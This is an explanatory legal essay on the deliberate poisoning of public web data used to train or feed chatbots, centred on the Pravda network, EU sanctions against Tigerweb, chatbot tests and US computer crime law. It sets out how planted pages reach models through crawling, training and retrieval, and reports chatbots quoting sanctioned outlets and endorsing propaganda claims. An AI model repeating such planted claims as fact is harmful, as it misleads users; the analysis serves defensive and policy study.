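# Legal responses to the deliberate corruption of public data used to train AI

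## What corrupting public training data means, and who is involved

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, learn from enormous amounts of text, most of which their makers copy from the open web. Anyone can publish there, so anyone can try to influence what a model later tells its users. Since 2025, researchers have argued that a Russian operation is attempting this by publishing millions of articles a year. No legislature has written a law with this act in mind. Which existing laws apply, and who would be responsible under them, depends a good deal on how a web page gets into a chatbot's answer.

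### Data poisoning and LLM grooming

Data poisoning means deliberately placing corrupted material where it will enter an AI model's training data. The person, company or state that does this is the poisoner. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) describes two aims a poisoner might have. One is to reach the people who will use a future model, by getting it to produce particular claims or recommendations. This is the aim of propagandists. The other is to damage the model itself, for instance so that it answers certain phrases with nonsense.

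LLM grooming is the usual name for propagandists' mass publication of slanted or false text so that language models learn or retrieve it. The term comes from *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025), a study by the American Sunlight Project, a US group that tracks disinformation. Grooming is broader than data poisoning in one respect, because it includes pages planted for a chatbot's live web search, even if they never enter any training data. The text also need not be false. A faithful translation of a Russian ministry's press release would count if it were published on a hundred sites at once for machines to collect.

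Many things look like grooming from the outside. A local paper that misreports a casualty figure puts a falsehood into training data, but by mistake. RT, the Russian state broadcaster, runs a polished site for human readers, and its articles are ordinary propaganda even if a model picks them up. Companies tune their web pages so that chatbots will mention their products. The American Sunlight Project acknowledges this growing industry and says grooming differs in its "malign intent" to make models reproduce a narrative or worldview.

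The definition therefore depends mostly on purpose. The page, the server and the crawler's copy can be the same in an innocent case and a guilty one, which makes guilt harder to prove in court. Much of the conduct is also lawful in itself. The EEAS (2026), the EU's diplomatic service, defines foreign information manipulation and interference (FIMI), its term for covert or deceptive influence campaigns from abroad, as a "mostly non-illegal pattern of behaviour".

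### The Pravda network

Most of the debate turns on one example, the Pravda network, a large group of websites that copy pro-Kremlin material and republish it in translation. The French government service that watches for foreign digital interference exposed it in February 2024, in VIGINUM's *Portal Kombat* (2024), and Portal Kombat remains its other name. "Pravda" is Russian for "truth", and the sites have no link with the Russian media outlets of that name, according to DFRLab's *Russia’s so-called “Pravda” network expands worldwide* (2025). (DFRLab is the Digital Forensic Research Lab of the Atlantic Council, a US think tank.)

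VIGINUM counted 193 sites. The oldest date from 2013 and carried sports results and municipal news for Russian and Ukrainian towns. After Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, the operators added 41 sites for Russian speakers in Ukraine, and in June 2023 they launched five "Pravda" portals aimed at Western countries. Those five published 152,464 articles in under three months. Software copied all the text from Telegram channels, Russian news agencies and official websites, then machine-translated it, with errors such as translating the surname of the foreign minister, Catherine Colonna, as "the Column" in one French article.

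Within weeks of its exposure, the network had expanded across the EU, as fact-checkers reported in EDMO's *Russian disinformation network Pravda grew bigger in the EU* (2024). By early 2025 the American Sunlight Project had found 97 sites on 182 domains and subdomains, with new targets in Africa, Asia, the Middle East and North America, and estimated the output at more than 3.6 million articles a year. The estimate is rough because the researchers extrapolated from what ten randomly chosen sites published in 48 hours, which ranged from three articles on the Guinea-Bissau site to 1,112 on the Serbian-language one. The true number is probably higher, since the sample missed some of the busiest sites, such as the US site with 3,474 articles.

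Later counts differ, partly because the operators keep moving sites to new addresses and researchers group them differently. *Link by link* (2025), from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which researches extremism and disinformation, put the total at 87 sites and more than 5.8 million articles since 2014. DFRLab's *Sanctioned Kremlin-affiliated content persists via Pravda Network* gives more than 150 websites and more than eighty languages as of spring 2026, with the Russian outlets TASS, RIA Novosti, Lenta, Komsomolskaya Pravda and RT as the main sources. By then the EU had sanctioned Tigerweb, the Crimean company behind the network, but the sites were still publishing.

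Almost nobody reads the Pravda network's sites. The US site drew 955 visits in December 2024, and the average visitor stayed for 29 seconds. Half of the 67 Telegram channels attached to the sites had eight subscribers or fewer. The sites had no search function, scrolling often failed, and pictures covered text. The American Sunlight Project reasoned that people who wanted human readers would not build such sites, so the likely audience was the automated crawlers that feed search engines and training datasets. The operators had also worked on the sites' search rankings. The first Pravda-branded domain dates from February 2023, three months after the launch of ChatGPT.

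The researchers inferred this purpose from the network's design and readership, and they cite no order, contract or admission from the operators. They also suggested that the operators might have two other motives alongside it, which are to saturate the web so that people come across the material, and to exploit the tendency to believe what one has heard several times from different places. DFRLab gives a simpler motive, which is to get the output of sanctioned outlets back in front of foreign readers. The copying began on sites that predate ChatGPT by years, which weakens the timing as evidence for the inferred purpose. An operator with working software and a small budget might have added countries because it was cheap to do so. The tiny readership could also mean that the network tried to attract human readers and failed.

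There is some indirect support from John Mark Dougan, an American living in Moscow. The Decoder, a technology news site, quotes him telling a conference there that the more varied such material is, the more it influences "the future AI". His remark shows that the idea was circulating in Moscow, but not what Tigerweb intended. Official language has been correspondingly inconsistent. The foreword to the EEAS report treats grooming as an established fact, while the body says only that the network is "suspected" of it.

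### From publication to training

In early February 2026 the website of Radio Prima, a local Belgian station that mostly covers entertainment, published a short item claiming that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, had told the Belgian prime minister, Bart De Wever, by phone that the situation at the front was catastrophic and that Ukraine was running out of soldiers. On 3 February nine Telegram channels and twenty Pravda sites posted the story, in eleven languages. DFRLab traced the spread, found no government statement or independent report of the call, and concluded that it probably never took place.

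DFRLab's trace stops at the reposting. The later steps have to be pieced together from other pages of the same kind.

In March 2025 DFRLab and the Finnish company CheckFirst reported finding 1,907 links to the network on 1,672 Wikipedia pages in 44 languages (DFRLab, *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X*). VIGINUM had earlier caught a user adding two Pravda articles as sources to a French entry on a naval operation in the Red Sea, one day after the entry was created. But nearly four-fifths of the links were on Russian and Ukrainian pages, many of them biographies or accounts of local politics, and the most cited domain was one of the older sites, about Crimea. Many editors may simply have thought they were citing an ordinary news aggregator. On X, the researchers found 153 Community Notes (corrections that users attach to posts) with links to the network, and most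 of those notes were debunking it.

Journalists also link to Pravda articles. ISD found 919 outside sites that had linked to them within a year, and reviewed one page from each of the 303 that publish in English. It found that 81% of those pages treated the Pravda article as credible, including pages at The Atlantic, Politico and Forbes. Search engines treat links as a sign of trust, so even a page that refutes an article can raise the article's ranking by linking to it.

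Then a crawler copies the page. The most important public collection is Common Crawl, a free archive of the web that adds roughly two billion pages with each release and supplies much of the text for open AI development. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) found 37 articles from the English-language Pravda site in the archive as of November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. The site's operators publish a directory of their articles, which makes them easy to crawl. By contrast, Glassbridge, a network of Chinese public relations firms that pushes state media content under other names, built many of its pages so that the text appears only once a browser runs a script. Common Crawl's software doesn't run scripts, so it archived those pages without their text.

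Forty thousand pages is a very small share of billions, and developers do not train on the raw archive. The developer or a separate dataset maker first extracts the text and removes duplicates, spam and poor writing. Graf and colleagues point out that the poisoner directly controls none of this. Site owners decide whether strangers can post on their pages, crawl operators decide what to copy, and developers decide what to keep. Most planted text is lost along the way, but the researchers conclude that enough can survive to matter.

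A developer can also filter out propaganda deliberately. *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Latvian company Tilde did this for a model covering 34 European languages. Tilde blocked web domains banned in the EU for spreading propaganda, but still found anti-Ukrainian material in the remaining Russian text. It then sorted the Russian documents into 200 topic clusters and deleted those whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT issues, about 5% of the total. This presumably also removed some honest reporting on the war.

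The text that survives goes into pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text by adjusting billions of internal numbers called weights. A model can reproduce text that recurs often enough nearly word for word, even though the weights don't store copies of pages. DFRLab tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base, a model without the later training that turns it into a chatbot. Given the opening of a January 2023 RT article about supposed US biological laboratories in Ukraine, the model completed the article almost verbatim. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times in 2023. The same test on a site from Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, produced nothing, despite nearly 10,000 archived pages.

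Finally, a user asks a chatbot about laboratories in Ukraine and gets an answer generated from the model's weights, with no source attached. Testing whether a model can recite the RT article from its first sentence does not show how much the article would influence that answer, because reciting a text is different from asserting its claims to someone who asks. Even that test was impossible for the Pravda network, because most of its articles are newer than Llama's training data, which ends in December 2023.

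### The shorter path through retrieval

Many chatbots now search the web while they answer, a process called retrieval. The system turns the user's question into a search, fetches a handful of pages, and gives them to the model to read before it writes. The answer usually includes links. The Zelenskyy story could reach users this way within hours of a search engine indexing it, even if the developer had finished training the model a year earlier.

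The path works best on topics with little reliable coverage, known as data voids. On these topics, models fetch whatever sites are available, including sites built to fill the gap, according to the Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026). Search engines had this weakness before models did. In its 2023 tests, VIGINUM did not find the French Pravda site among the top results for "France Ukraine", but the site ranked first on Google for the unusual query "leader palestine syndicate".

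The British think tank Demos calls the tactic "RAG poisoning", after retrieval-augmented generation, the technical name for this kind of search. In one example from a Demos study, reported in InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026), a model from the French company Mistral confirmed a false story that senior Ukrainian officials were mining cryptocurrency at state power stations. Its source was the Foundation to Battle Injustice, which the late Yevgeny Prigozhin founded and the EU has sanctioned. In what they called a simple test, DFRLab and CheckFirst tried ChatGPT, Copilot, Perplexity and Gemini on Pravda content, and none of the four warned them against using the network. It is much less clear how often ordinary users encounter the network's pages. *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026), a NATO-accredited centre's study of election questions, found that the network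 supplied only 1% of the citations to hostile-state sources.

For a lawyer, the two paths are almost different events, because material used in training stays in the model after its source is removed. Suppose somebody publishes a page in 2023, a crawler copies it that year, a developer trains on the copy in 2024 and a chatbot repeats the claim in 2026. Deleting the page in 2026 doesn't change the model, and neither does a sanction or court order that comes after the copying, unless it reaches the developer. DFRLab says that only a full and very expensive retraining removes the material; Graf and colleagues say, more cautiously, that retraining from scratch may be necessary. Proof is also harder, because the chatbot's answer doesn't link to the page and outsiders seldom know what a developer trained on.

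When a chatbot uses retrieval, it repeats a live page. The link usually shows where the claim came from, an order can target the page or the domain, and a provider that blocks the domain changes its chatbot's answers from then on. But the operators can register a new domain the next day, which is why Re: Russia, a site that publishes analysis of Russian politics, compares the network to a hydra. Chatbots also draw on both their weights and fetched pages in a single reply. A claimant who cannot tell which of them produced the offending sentence will struggle to say whose conduct caused it.

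### Who might have to answer for it

The poisoner is the obvious target for legal action but the hardest to reach. Tigerweb is based in occupied Crimea, where no European court can enforce a judgment, and it mostly republishes other people's words. French investigators did at least identify Tigerweb, whereas 65% of the incidents that the EEAS recorded in 2025 remain unattributed.

The poisoner rents a server from a web host. VIGINUM found the five Western-facing portals on a server in Russia. A host inside the EU would have to obey an EU order, but it cannot tell from a page of translated news that its customer is publishing for machines, and the customer can move to another host.

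Dataset makers copy the web in bulk and may never train a model themselves. A law could require Common Crawl, for example, to exclude known propaganda sites. But researchers use its archive to study what propagandists are doing, and DFRLab's audit depended on those pages being there.

The developer collects the data and trains the model, so it has more control than anyone else over what goes in. It would also ordinarily be considered a victim of the poisoning, since it did not write the planted text and often could not have recognised it. No developer could meet a duty to catch every planted page among billions. A duty to try is easier to defend, though Tilde's experience suggests that developers would discard some legitimate text in the process.

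The chatbot provider, the company that offers the service to the public, can be a different firm from the one that trained the model. DFRLab, for example, ran its Llama tests on a Meta model that another company, Hyperbolic, hosted. Such a provider can block domains from live search, but it cannot remove a claim from weights that another firm trained.

The search engine that supplies the chatbot with pages may belong to yet another company. That company makes no false statement itself. It ranks pages, partly by the links to them, including links from journalists, Wikipedia editors and even debunkers. It can fairly object that the chatbot, not the search engine, presented a doubtful page's claims as fact.

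Users are usually the people deceived, but they also pass claims on. Re: Russia thinks it plausible that some Wikipedia editors already change articles based on what chatbots tell them, which would put the claims back on the web for the next crawl. Users may therefore contribute to the damage, but few people would defend a law that punished them for believing a chatbot.

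## The case for sanctions against those who plant the material

Supporters of sanctions would target the poisoner first, because nobody else who handles the planted text intends harm. Hosts, dataset makers, developers and search engines mostly pass it along without knowing what it is. On this view, a law that held a developer liable for Tigerweb's work would punish a company for being deceived and do nothing to stop Tigerweb. The UK government, in *UK action against Russian foreign information warfare* (2026), promises to "expose and attribute" hostile activity and to "disrupt those responsible".

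Sanctions also avoid some of the difficulties of a court case. A prosecutor needs a crime and a defendant who can be brought to court, and in grooming cases often has neither. Ministers can sanction a company in occupied Crimea without arresting anyone. They don't have to show that a particular page was false or that a chatbot repeated it, although their reasons must survive review by a court. Tigerweb can ignore a French judgment, but sanctions also bind third parties, so a German web host that supplied Tigerweb would risk a penalty.

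The EU has two kinds of sanction it can use here, which people often confuse. An asset freeze cuts named people and companies off from money and other resources. A broadcasting ban forbids everyone else from distributing the content of named outlets. The lists are separate, so a company can be on one and not the other.

### Asset freezes under the 2024 regime

On 8 October 2024 the Council of the EU, where ministers from the member states must agree sanctions unanimously, created a regime for Russia's "destabilising activities". *Council Decision (CFSP) 2024/2643* (2024) allows the Council to list people and companies that have carried out, supported, benefited from or facilitated actions or policies attributable to the Russian government that threaten democracy, stability or security in the EU or elsewhere. One qualifying method is "the use of information manipulation and interference".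 The manipulation originally had to be "coordinated", but ministers dropped that word in May 2025.

The criterion doesn't mention AI, but it is broad enough to cover material planted for AI training. The material doesn't have to be false, be read by people or have a measurable effect, so a network that republished genuine ministry press releases for crawlers to collect could qualify. But the criterion does require a connection to the Russian government. It would not cover a company that plants praise for its own products online, or Glassbridge, the network that spreads Chinese state media, unless Glassbridge was also working for the Russian government.

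*Council Regulation (EU) 2024/2642* (2024) freezes everything a listed party owns or controls and forbids others to make funds or "economic resources" available to it, directly or indirectly. Economic resources are assets of any kind, other than money, that someone could use to obtain funds, goods or services. Listed individuals are also banned from entering the EU.

These rules bind everyone on EU territory, EU nationals anywhere and companies incorporated in a member state. They also bind any other company for business it does at least partly in the EU, which would include an American developer's sales to European customers. A company escapes liability if it did not know, and had no reasonable cause to suspect, that it was breaking the rules. It cannot use that defence if it skipped simple checks of public information. Each member state sets its own penalties and brings its own cases.

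In May 2025 the Council gave itself further powers under the same regime. It can now ban transactions involving particular physical assets, including parts of digital networks, and dealings with companies that give technical help to listed parties. It also added a second broadcasting ban, but the consolidated text of July 2025 lists no outlet under it.

### The broadcasting ban

The older broadcasting ban matters more in practice. The Council of the EU's *Council Regulation (EU) 2022/350* (2022), adopted days after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, added Article 2f to Regulation 833/2014, the EU's main set of economic sanctions on Russia. The article forbids operators to broadcast anything by the outlets named in an annex, or to "enable, facilitate or otherwise contribute" to its broadcast, by any means, including cable, satellite and the internet.

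The EU's ban first targeted RT and Sputnik. *EU restrictive measures in response to situation in Ukraine*, from the Irish media regulator Coimisiún na Meán, records eight more outlets that came under the ban in April 2025. The ban now covers RIA Novosti and Lenta, two of the Pravda network's five main sources, but not TASS, which is also one of the five.

The regulation doesn't define "operator". The European Commission (2023) took it to mean anyone carrying on a commercial or professional activity. The EU's highest court disagreed in July 2026 in *Traugott Ickeroth* (CJEU, 2026), a German criminal case against three people suspected of broadcasting RT videos, and the European Commission (2026) rewrote its guidance later that month. AI companies have little to gain from this dispute, because selling a chatbot is a commercial activity on any definition. They might be more concerned that breaking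 the ban is a criminal offence in Germany (Global Sanctions, *European Court of Justice interprets ‘operator’ in Russia Reg 833 broadcast prohibition*, 2026).

Member states also enforce this ban, but unevenly. In April 2026, DFRLab found that several European internet providers blocked rt.com, while a mirror site that RT had registered on 6 March 2022, within a week of the ban's adoption, still opened throughout the EU.

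### Tigerweb and later listings

On 15 July 2025 the Council listed Tigerweb and its founder, Yevgeny Shevchenko, under the 2024 regime. These listings are the nearest thing to a test case for sanctions against grooming. The Council explained briefly that Tigerweb operates Portal Kombat, which "disseminates pro-Russian content" and targets several Western countries through so-called informational portals, and that Tigerweb is "therefore" involved in implementing policies attributable to the Russian government. In the two entries, the Council cited no false story, named no Russian official and didn't mention AI. The listings suggest that mass republication in Moscow's interest is enough for a listing, but they don't establish that an attempt to influence language models would be enough by itself.

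Nine months later, DFRLab found the sites still publishing heavily and open to readers in the EU. This is probably because Tigerweb and the server that VIGINUM traced are both beyond the EU's reach, and if the company keeps no money in the EU and buys nothing there, a freeze has very little effect on it. DFRLab wants member states and platforms to apply sanctions more consistently, but even perfect enforcement of the freeze would not take a Russian server offline. The Council could instead add the sites to a broadcasting ban, which would give internet providers a reason to block them. The operators would presumably respond with new domains, as RT did.

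Governments have had more visible results against sites that depend on a brand. In December 2025 the UK listed Euromore and Golos, two nominally independent news sites, and Pravfond, a Russian state foundation that, according to leaked reports, had funded them. Both sites then stopped their regular operations. EEAS's *Russian hybrid threats* records that the EU listed Euromore and Pravfond on 21 April 2026 and called Euromore an unofficial relay for pro-Kremlin media. Three weeks later the UK listed Euroview and Govorit, two new sites that it said had been set up to continue the old ones' work. The sanctions evidently disrupted the operation, but its backers started again in less than five months.

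The Social Design Agency, the Moscow contractor behind Doppelgänger, is a harder case for supporters of sanctions. The EU first sanctioned it in July 2023 over the war in Ukraine, but investigations by The Insider (2026) describe it coordinating disinformation before Armenia's election in June 2026 and working through fake expert organisations in Israel.

Governments have since sanctioned the agency's staff. On 11 May 2026 the UK listed 49 of the agency's employees in a package of 85 names, announced in the UK government's *UK targets hostile and heinous Russian activity with latest sanctions*. On 16 November the EU sanctioned the agency, 24 of its staff and six pro-Kremlin commentators under the 2024 regime, according to the Council of the EU's *Russia’s FIMI and malicious cyber activities* (2026). The Council alleged that major foreign operations need approval from Sergei Kiriyenko, the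 first deputy chief of staff in the Russian presidential administration.

The agency was already subject to a freeze, so the second listing has little immediate effect. But Martin (2026) points out in *EU sanctions pro-Russia hackers, two dozen staff at Kremlin disinformation contractor* that the newer regime would let the EU ban transactions involving the agency's servers. The listed staff include caricaturists and a system administrator. People in such jobs may care more than their employer about foreign travel and bank accounts, and some may decide that the work is not worth the sanctions. This is a reasonable hope, but no evidence supports it so far.

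Pressure on suppliers may be more effective, at least when they have other customers to lose. In May 2025 the EU sanctioned Stark Industries Solutions, a web host with a maildrop address in London, for services intended to hide Russian operations from European law enforcement. In November 2025 the UK sanctioned another host, AEZA Group, for its services to the Social Design Agency. The governments accused both companies of serving hostile operations, and Stark of deliberately concealing them, so neither case makes an ordinary host responsible for every customer.

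### How chatbots handle sanctioned outlets

Sanctions listings have not stopped publication of the material, so campaigners have begun to ask whether the companies that pass it on are themselves breaking sanctions. Three groups have tested how chatbots handle the material.

In the most direct test, the press freedom organisation Reporters Without Borders (RSF) asked six chatbots in June and August 2026 for news from RT, Sputnik and other sanctioned outlets. The Insider reports that ChatGPT, Claude and Grok provided summaries, links and word-for-word excerpts, and did not consistently mention the sanctions. Euronews' *AI chatbots serve up content from Russia's sanctioned state-run outlets, RSF finds* (2026) reports that a chatbot sometimes did this after opening a web page that said the outlet was under sanctions. Google's Gemini and Mistral's Vibe complied only after RSF repeated the request.

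Only Meta AI refused these direct requests. RSF concludes that compliance is technically possible, which is surely right for requests of this kind, because a provider can block a known outlet by name. RSF wants the EU to investigate OpenAI and start infringement proceedings against the other providers. OpenAI replied that it took the findings seriously and would "look more closely".

RSF's testers asked chatbots directly for the banned outlets. This is a good test of whether a chatbot will distribute the outlets' content to someone who wants it, but it does not show how often people come across that content by accident.

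Demos came closer to that question in the study of the Foundation to Battle Injustice that produced the cryptocurrency example. *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026) reports that the researchers prompted models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and Mistral, in English, German and French, about 50 claims from ten of the foundation's articles. One claim was that Ukraine was putting the bodies of dead soldiers into meat products.

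In *AI Manipulation*, Miller examines 3,000 model responses. Of these, 16.6% served the propagandists' interests, either by endorsing the claims or by treating the foundation's reporting as a legitimate part of a debate. Another 30.9% discussed the topic without revealing that the source was under sanctions. About 52% rejected or debunked the claims in some way. All five models cited the foundation favourably at least once.

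The researchers took their prompts from the propaganda itself, choosing lurid stories that reputable outlets would hardly cover. The results therefore show how the models respond when someone has already heard such a story and asks about it. OpenAI objected that the study used GPT-4.1 Mini, a retired model that was available only to developers and not in ChatGPT. Mistral likewise distinguished the raw model in the study from its finished product. Both objections are fair if the question is what the public sees today, although outside companies build services on raw models.

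In October 2025 ISD had published results for more ordinary questions. Its analysts asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek about the war in five languages, using internet connections in Spain, France, Germany and Italy for those countries' languages. Nearly 18% of the 300 responses cited sources attributable to the Russian state. According to the Odessa Journal, the share was slightly over 10% for neutral questions and roughly 25% for "malicious" ones that invited a pro-Russian answer. ISD's category includes official state channels and loosely linked sites as well as banned media, and its *Talking Points* (2025) describes many of the sources, but not all, as sanctioned in the EU. A response could also cite RT to contradict it, so the figures don't measure the rate of sanctions breaches.

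### Whether a developer breaks either rule

The asset freeze is the weaker basis for a case against a developer. A developer that copies a Pravda page gives Tigerweb nothing in return. It would clearly break the rule if it paid for the articles or for a licence to train on them. A link in a chatbot's answer is a harder case, because it sends visitors to the site. Espreso's *AI chatbots quietly driving hundreds of thousands of users to Kremlin propaganda* (2026) reports that Insight News Media found chatbots had sent at least 300,000 visits to eight Kremlin-linked sites in the last quarter of 2025. A site can sell advertising against its traffic, so a prosecutor could call each visit an economic resource made available "indirectly". This stretches the definition a long way, since a visitor is not an asset that the chatbot provider owns and hands over. The argument is weaker still for a site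 without advertising.

Some campaigners read the listings more broadly. Science Feedback's *Sanctioned but Thriving* (2024) treats EU sanctions on both state media and prominent individual propagandists as making it illegal to host or broadcast their content to EU audiences. Article 2f does prohibit this for outlets under the broadcasting ban. For someone subject only to an asset freeze, the legality depends on whether a social media account or server space counts as an economic resource. There is a decent argument that it does, because the account holder can use it to raise money. However, a chatbot that quotes a listed person does not provide that person with an account or server space.

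The broadcasting ban fits better, at least for retrieval. When a user in Paris asks for today's RT headlines and receives a summary, excerpts and links, the provider has delivered RT's content to a member of the public through an application. The Commission interprets "broadcast" broadly, and Article 2f also covers anyone who helps. DFRLab confirmed in April 2026 that Google no longer shows RT's and Sputnik's websites in its European results. It would be strange if a search engine had to remove a link that a chatbot could display with a summary of the page.

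A provider could argue that a private reply to one person is not a broadcast in any normal sense. It could also argue, more persuasively, that newspapers regularly quote RT and nobody thinks they break sanctions by reporting its claims. A chatbot that explains what RT said about an event, identifies the outlet and sets the claim beside other evidence is doing something close to journalism. If it 
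supplies the day's RT news on request, it is replacing the banned website. The RSF tests produced answers of this second kind, which look hardest to defend. The Court of Justice has not ruled on either kind of answer.

Training is much further from broadcasting, because a developer that copies an RT article onto its own machines sends it to nobody. The provider of the finished chatbot might distribute the article later if the model reproduced it, as Llama did with the RT story about Ukrainian laboratories, and a prosecutor could then argue that the developer had enabled this. But a model usually restates a claim in new words and without a source. Article 2f bans content "by" the listed outlets, and a sentence that a chatbot generates after training on thousands of pages that repeat the same allegation is no longer recognisably RT's.

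Sanctions law is therefore weaker when a poisoner has got a model to repeat a banned outlet's claims as common knowledge than when a chatbot visibly quotes the outlet. The Pravda network adds to the problem by republishing RT's articles under other names. A translated article presumably remains RT's content, but a developer may not recognise it. The developer could say that it had no reason to suspect anything, a defence that Regulation 833/2014 also allows. That defence becomes less convincing as governments and researchers publish the network's addresses. Tilde, for example, already filters out banned domains.

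### The free-speech challenge

Article 2f bans whole outlets, including their accurate reports. RT France, the channel's French subsidiary, challenged the ban in the EU's General Court within days. It argued, among other things, that ministers had violated its freedom of expression and its right to a prior hearing. The court rejected the whole case on 27 July 2022, in *RT France v Council* (T-125/22).

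The judges accepted that the ban interfered with freedom of expression but found it justified. It had a legal basis and pursued the legitimate aims of protecting public order and security in the EU and putting pressure on Russia to end the war. They considered it proportionate because it was temporary and reversible, because the Russian state controlled RT France, and because the channel's coverage had supported the invasion. They thought milder measures, such as a warning banner or a ban on particular programmes, would not have worked as well. The ban also left RT France free to carry out research and interviews in the EU, although, as critics of the judgment have pointed out, this freedom was of little use to a television channel that could no longer broadcast there.

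The court has upheld other sanctions on similar grounds. In *Kiselev v Council* (2017), it upheld an asset freeze on Dmitry Kiselyov, the head of a Russian state news agency. In *A2B Connect and Others v Council* (2025), it dismissed Dutch internet providers' challenge to the broadcasting ban, which required them to block sites for their customers.

These rulings would help the Council if Tigerweb sued, but they don't settle the matter. RT and Kiselyov's agency were openly state media. Tigerweb is a small web company, and in its published reasons for the listing, the Council asserts a connection to Russian policy but doesn't describe any state control. But Tigerweb has less expression of its own to protect, since its software copies nearly everything it publishes.

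A ban on chatbot summaries would raise a different problem, because it would often restrict users who wanted to know what RT was saying. The judges in *RT France* had to consider viewers too, but that case concerned a channel that broadcast to the public in wartime. A student who asks for RT's version of an event in order to criticise it has a stronger claim to access than those viewers had. A provider could meet much of that claim by allowing attributed quotation in answers about propaganda, while refusing to act as a substitute for the banned site.

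### The American exemption for information

US sanctions law does not go nearly as far as the European ban. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the statute behind most US sanctions, gives the president wide power to block property and forbid transactions. But since 1988 it has barred the president from directly or indirectly restricting the import or export of information or "informational materials", and in 1994 Congress widened the exemption to cover any format or medium. Federal judges relied partly on this exemption in 2020 when they blocked the first Trump administration's restrictions on TikTok.

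The US government can still sanction poisoners, and it has sanctioned both RT and the Foundation to Battle Injustice. Americans may not pay sanctioned organisations or supply them with services such as hosting. Under Treasury regulations, the exemption generally excludes works that do not yet exist, so an American company could not commission new articles from a sanctioned outlet. But articles already on the web are very probably informational materials, and a US developer that copies them without payment would have a strong defence. Sanctions under this statute could not easily reproduce Article 2f. When US prosecutors moved against Doppelgänger's websites in 2024, they used seizure warrants for the domains.

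An American company can therefore do something lawful at home that may break the law in Europe. A provider can manage this conflict in retrieval by blocking RT for users in the EU and leaving it available elsewhere. The conflict is harder to manage in training because developers generally build one model for all their markets. If EU law did forbid training on banned outlets, a developer would have to remove them from the training data for everyone or build a separate European model. American users could then get a model whose training data European ministers had helped to select.

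## The case for criminal law: computer crime and foreign interference

Unlike the EU sanctions used against Tigerweb, computer crime laws don't require a link to the Russian government, so they could also apply to a commercial poisoner or a student who wants to make a chatbot talk nonsense. The argument for using them is that poisoning is an attack on a computer system. A model is a program on somebody's machines, the poisoner tries to change its behavior without the owner's consent, and the owner may have to pay for retraining. In *Is Tricking a Robot Hacking?*, Calo, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) point out that poisoned training data can make a system suddenly useless, much like flooding it with traffic, which is already a crime.

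Prosecutors can also obtain evidence that researchers cannot. Researchers had to infer the Pravda network's purpose from the design of its sites. When the FBI investigated Doppelgänger, it obtained notes that Ilya Gambashidze, founder of the Social Design Agency, took on at least 20 meetings of the Russian presidential administration, according to the US Department of Justice's *Affidavit in Support of Seizure Warrant* (2024). Similar notes from Tigerweb could show whether anyone there had language models in mind.

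### The American computer crime statute

The US Congress passed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in 1986 to deal with people who break into computers. Section 1030(a)(5)(A) comes closest to covering data poisoning. The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, *Intentional Damage to a Protected Computer*, requires the prosecution to prove that the defendant knowingly caused the transmission of a program, information, code or command to a computer, and by doing so intentionally damaged it without authorisation. The computer must also be "protected", which in practice means almost any computer connected to the internet.

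In *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research*, Siva Kumar, Penney and colleagues (2020) compared eight kinds of attack on AI systems and concluded that poisoning probably violates this provision. Their example is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations with the public. Trolls got it to post racist remarks within 24 hours, and Microsoft withdrew it. But the researchers assumed that the attacker is a registered user who types into the system. Someone who grooms models through the open web doesn't need an account with the developer or any contact with them.

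The transmission requirement may still be met, because the poisoner's server sends the page when the crawler asks for it, and the statute covers anyone who knowingly "causes" a transmission. American courts have also interpreted that word broadly. In *United States v. Mitra*, for example, they applied it to a radio signal that jammed a police dispatch system. But Calo and colleagues observe that judges tend to stretch the statute when public safety is at stake, and a page of translated war news threatens public safety far less directly than a blocked emergency line does. If Common Crawl made the copy, the prosecution would also have to trace the text from Common Crawl's machines to the developer's.

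Damage is harder to prove. The statute defines it as an impairment to the integrity or availability of data, programs, systems or information. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court said this definition focuses on technological harms, such as corrupted files. A developer that copies a Pravda article has an accurate copy, and after training, the model still runs as intended. The model may now repeat a lie about Ukrainian laboratories, but it also learned from many other pages that were wrong by accident.

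A charge would be more plausible if the planted text made the model respond to certain phrases with gibberish. Engineers would call that a fault, and the poisoner would have intended it. Propagandists, by contrast, need the model to keep working so that people trust it. A prosecutor could reply that they intend to make it less reliable on one subject, but it isn't clear that a court would call this damage.

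The computer crime charge is even weaker against material planted for retrieval than against material planted for training. Siva Kumar and colleagues see no damage when somebody tricks a system into giving a wrong answer, because the system is unchanged afterwards. Similar reasoning applies to a chatbot that reads a Pravda page during a live search and repeats it. The EU's broadcasting ban, however, is easier to apply to retrieval than to training.

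The biggest obstacle to prosecution is authorisation, because nobody breaks into the developer's computers. The developer's own crawler collects the corrupted data. Prosecutors have a good answer in *United States v. Thomas* (2017), where a federal appeals court upheld the conviction of an IT manager who deleted files and disabled backups on his employer's systems. The court reasoned that he had wide access to those systems but no permission to do that particular damage. By the same reasoning, a developer that lets its crawler copy pages has not given anyone permission to corrupt its model.

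Calo and colleagues imagine a case that is harder to call hacking. A lender trains a model on examples of behaviour that internet users submit and rate from risky to risk averse. Some teenagers submit thousands of pictures of skateboarders and rate them all as risk averse. One of the teenagers, whose social media page is full of skateboarding pictures, then gets a loan and defaults. The teenagers arguably planted a hidden flaw in the system, but they did only what the lender invited them to do. The closest real case is *United States v. Kane*, in which a gambler discovered that pressing buttons in a certain order made a video poker machine declare him the winner. The court refused to treat this as hacking because he had not bypassed any security measure.

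*Kane* doesn't settle the matter, because it concerned access to a computer rather than damage to one. But the web poisoner has an even better defence than the teenagers, since the developer has no say over what strangers put on their own sites. The manager in *Thomas*, by contrast, worked for the company whose files he deleted. If lack of permission were enough to convict an outsider, anyone who published material knowing it would make a model worse could be a criminal, including artists who alter their own images to spoil them for training.

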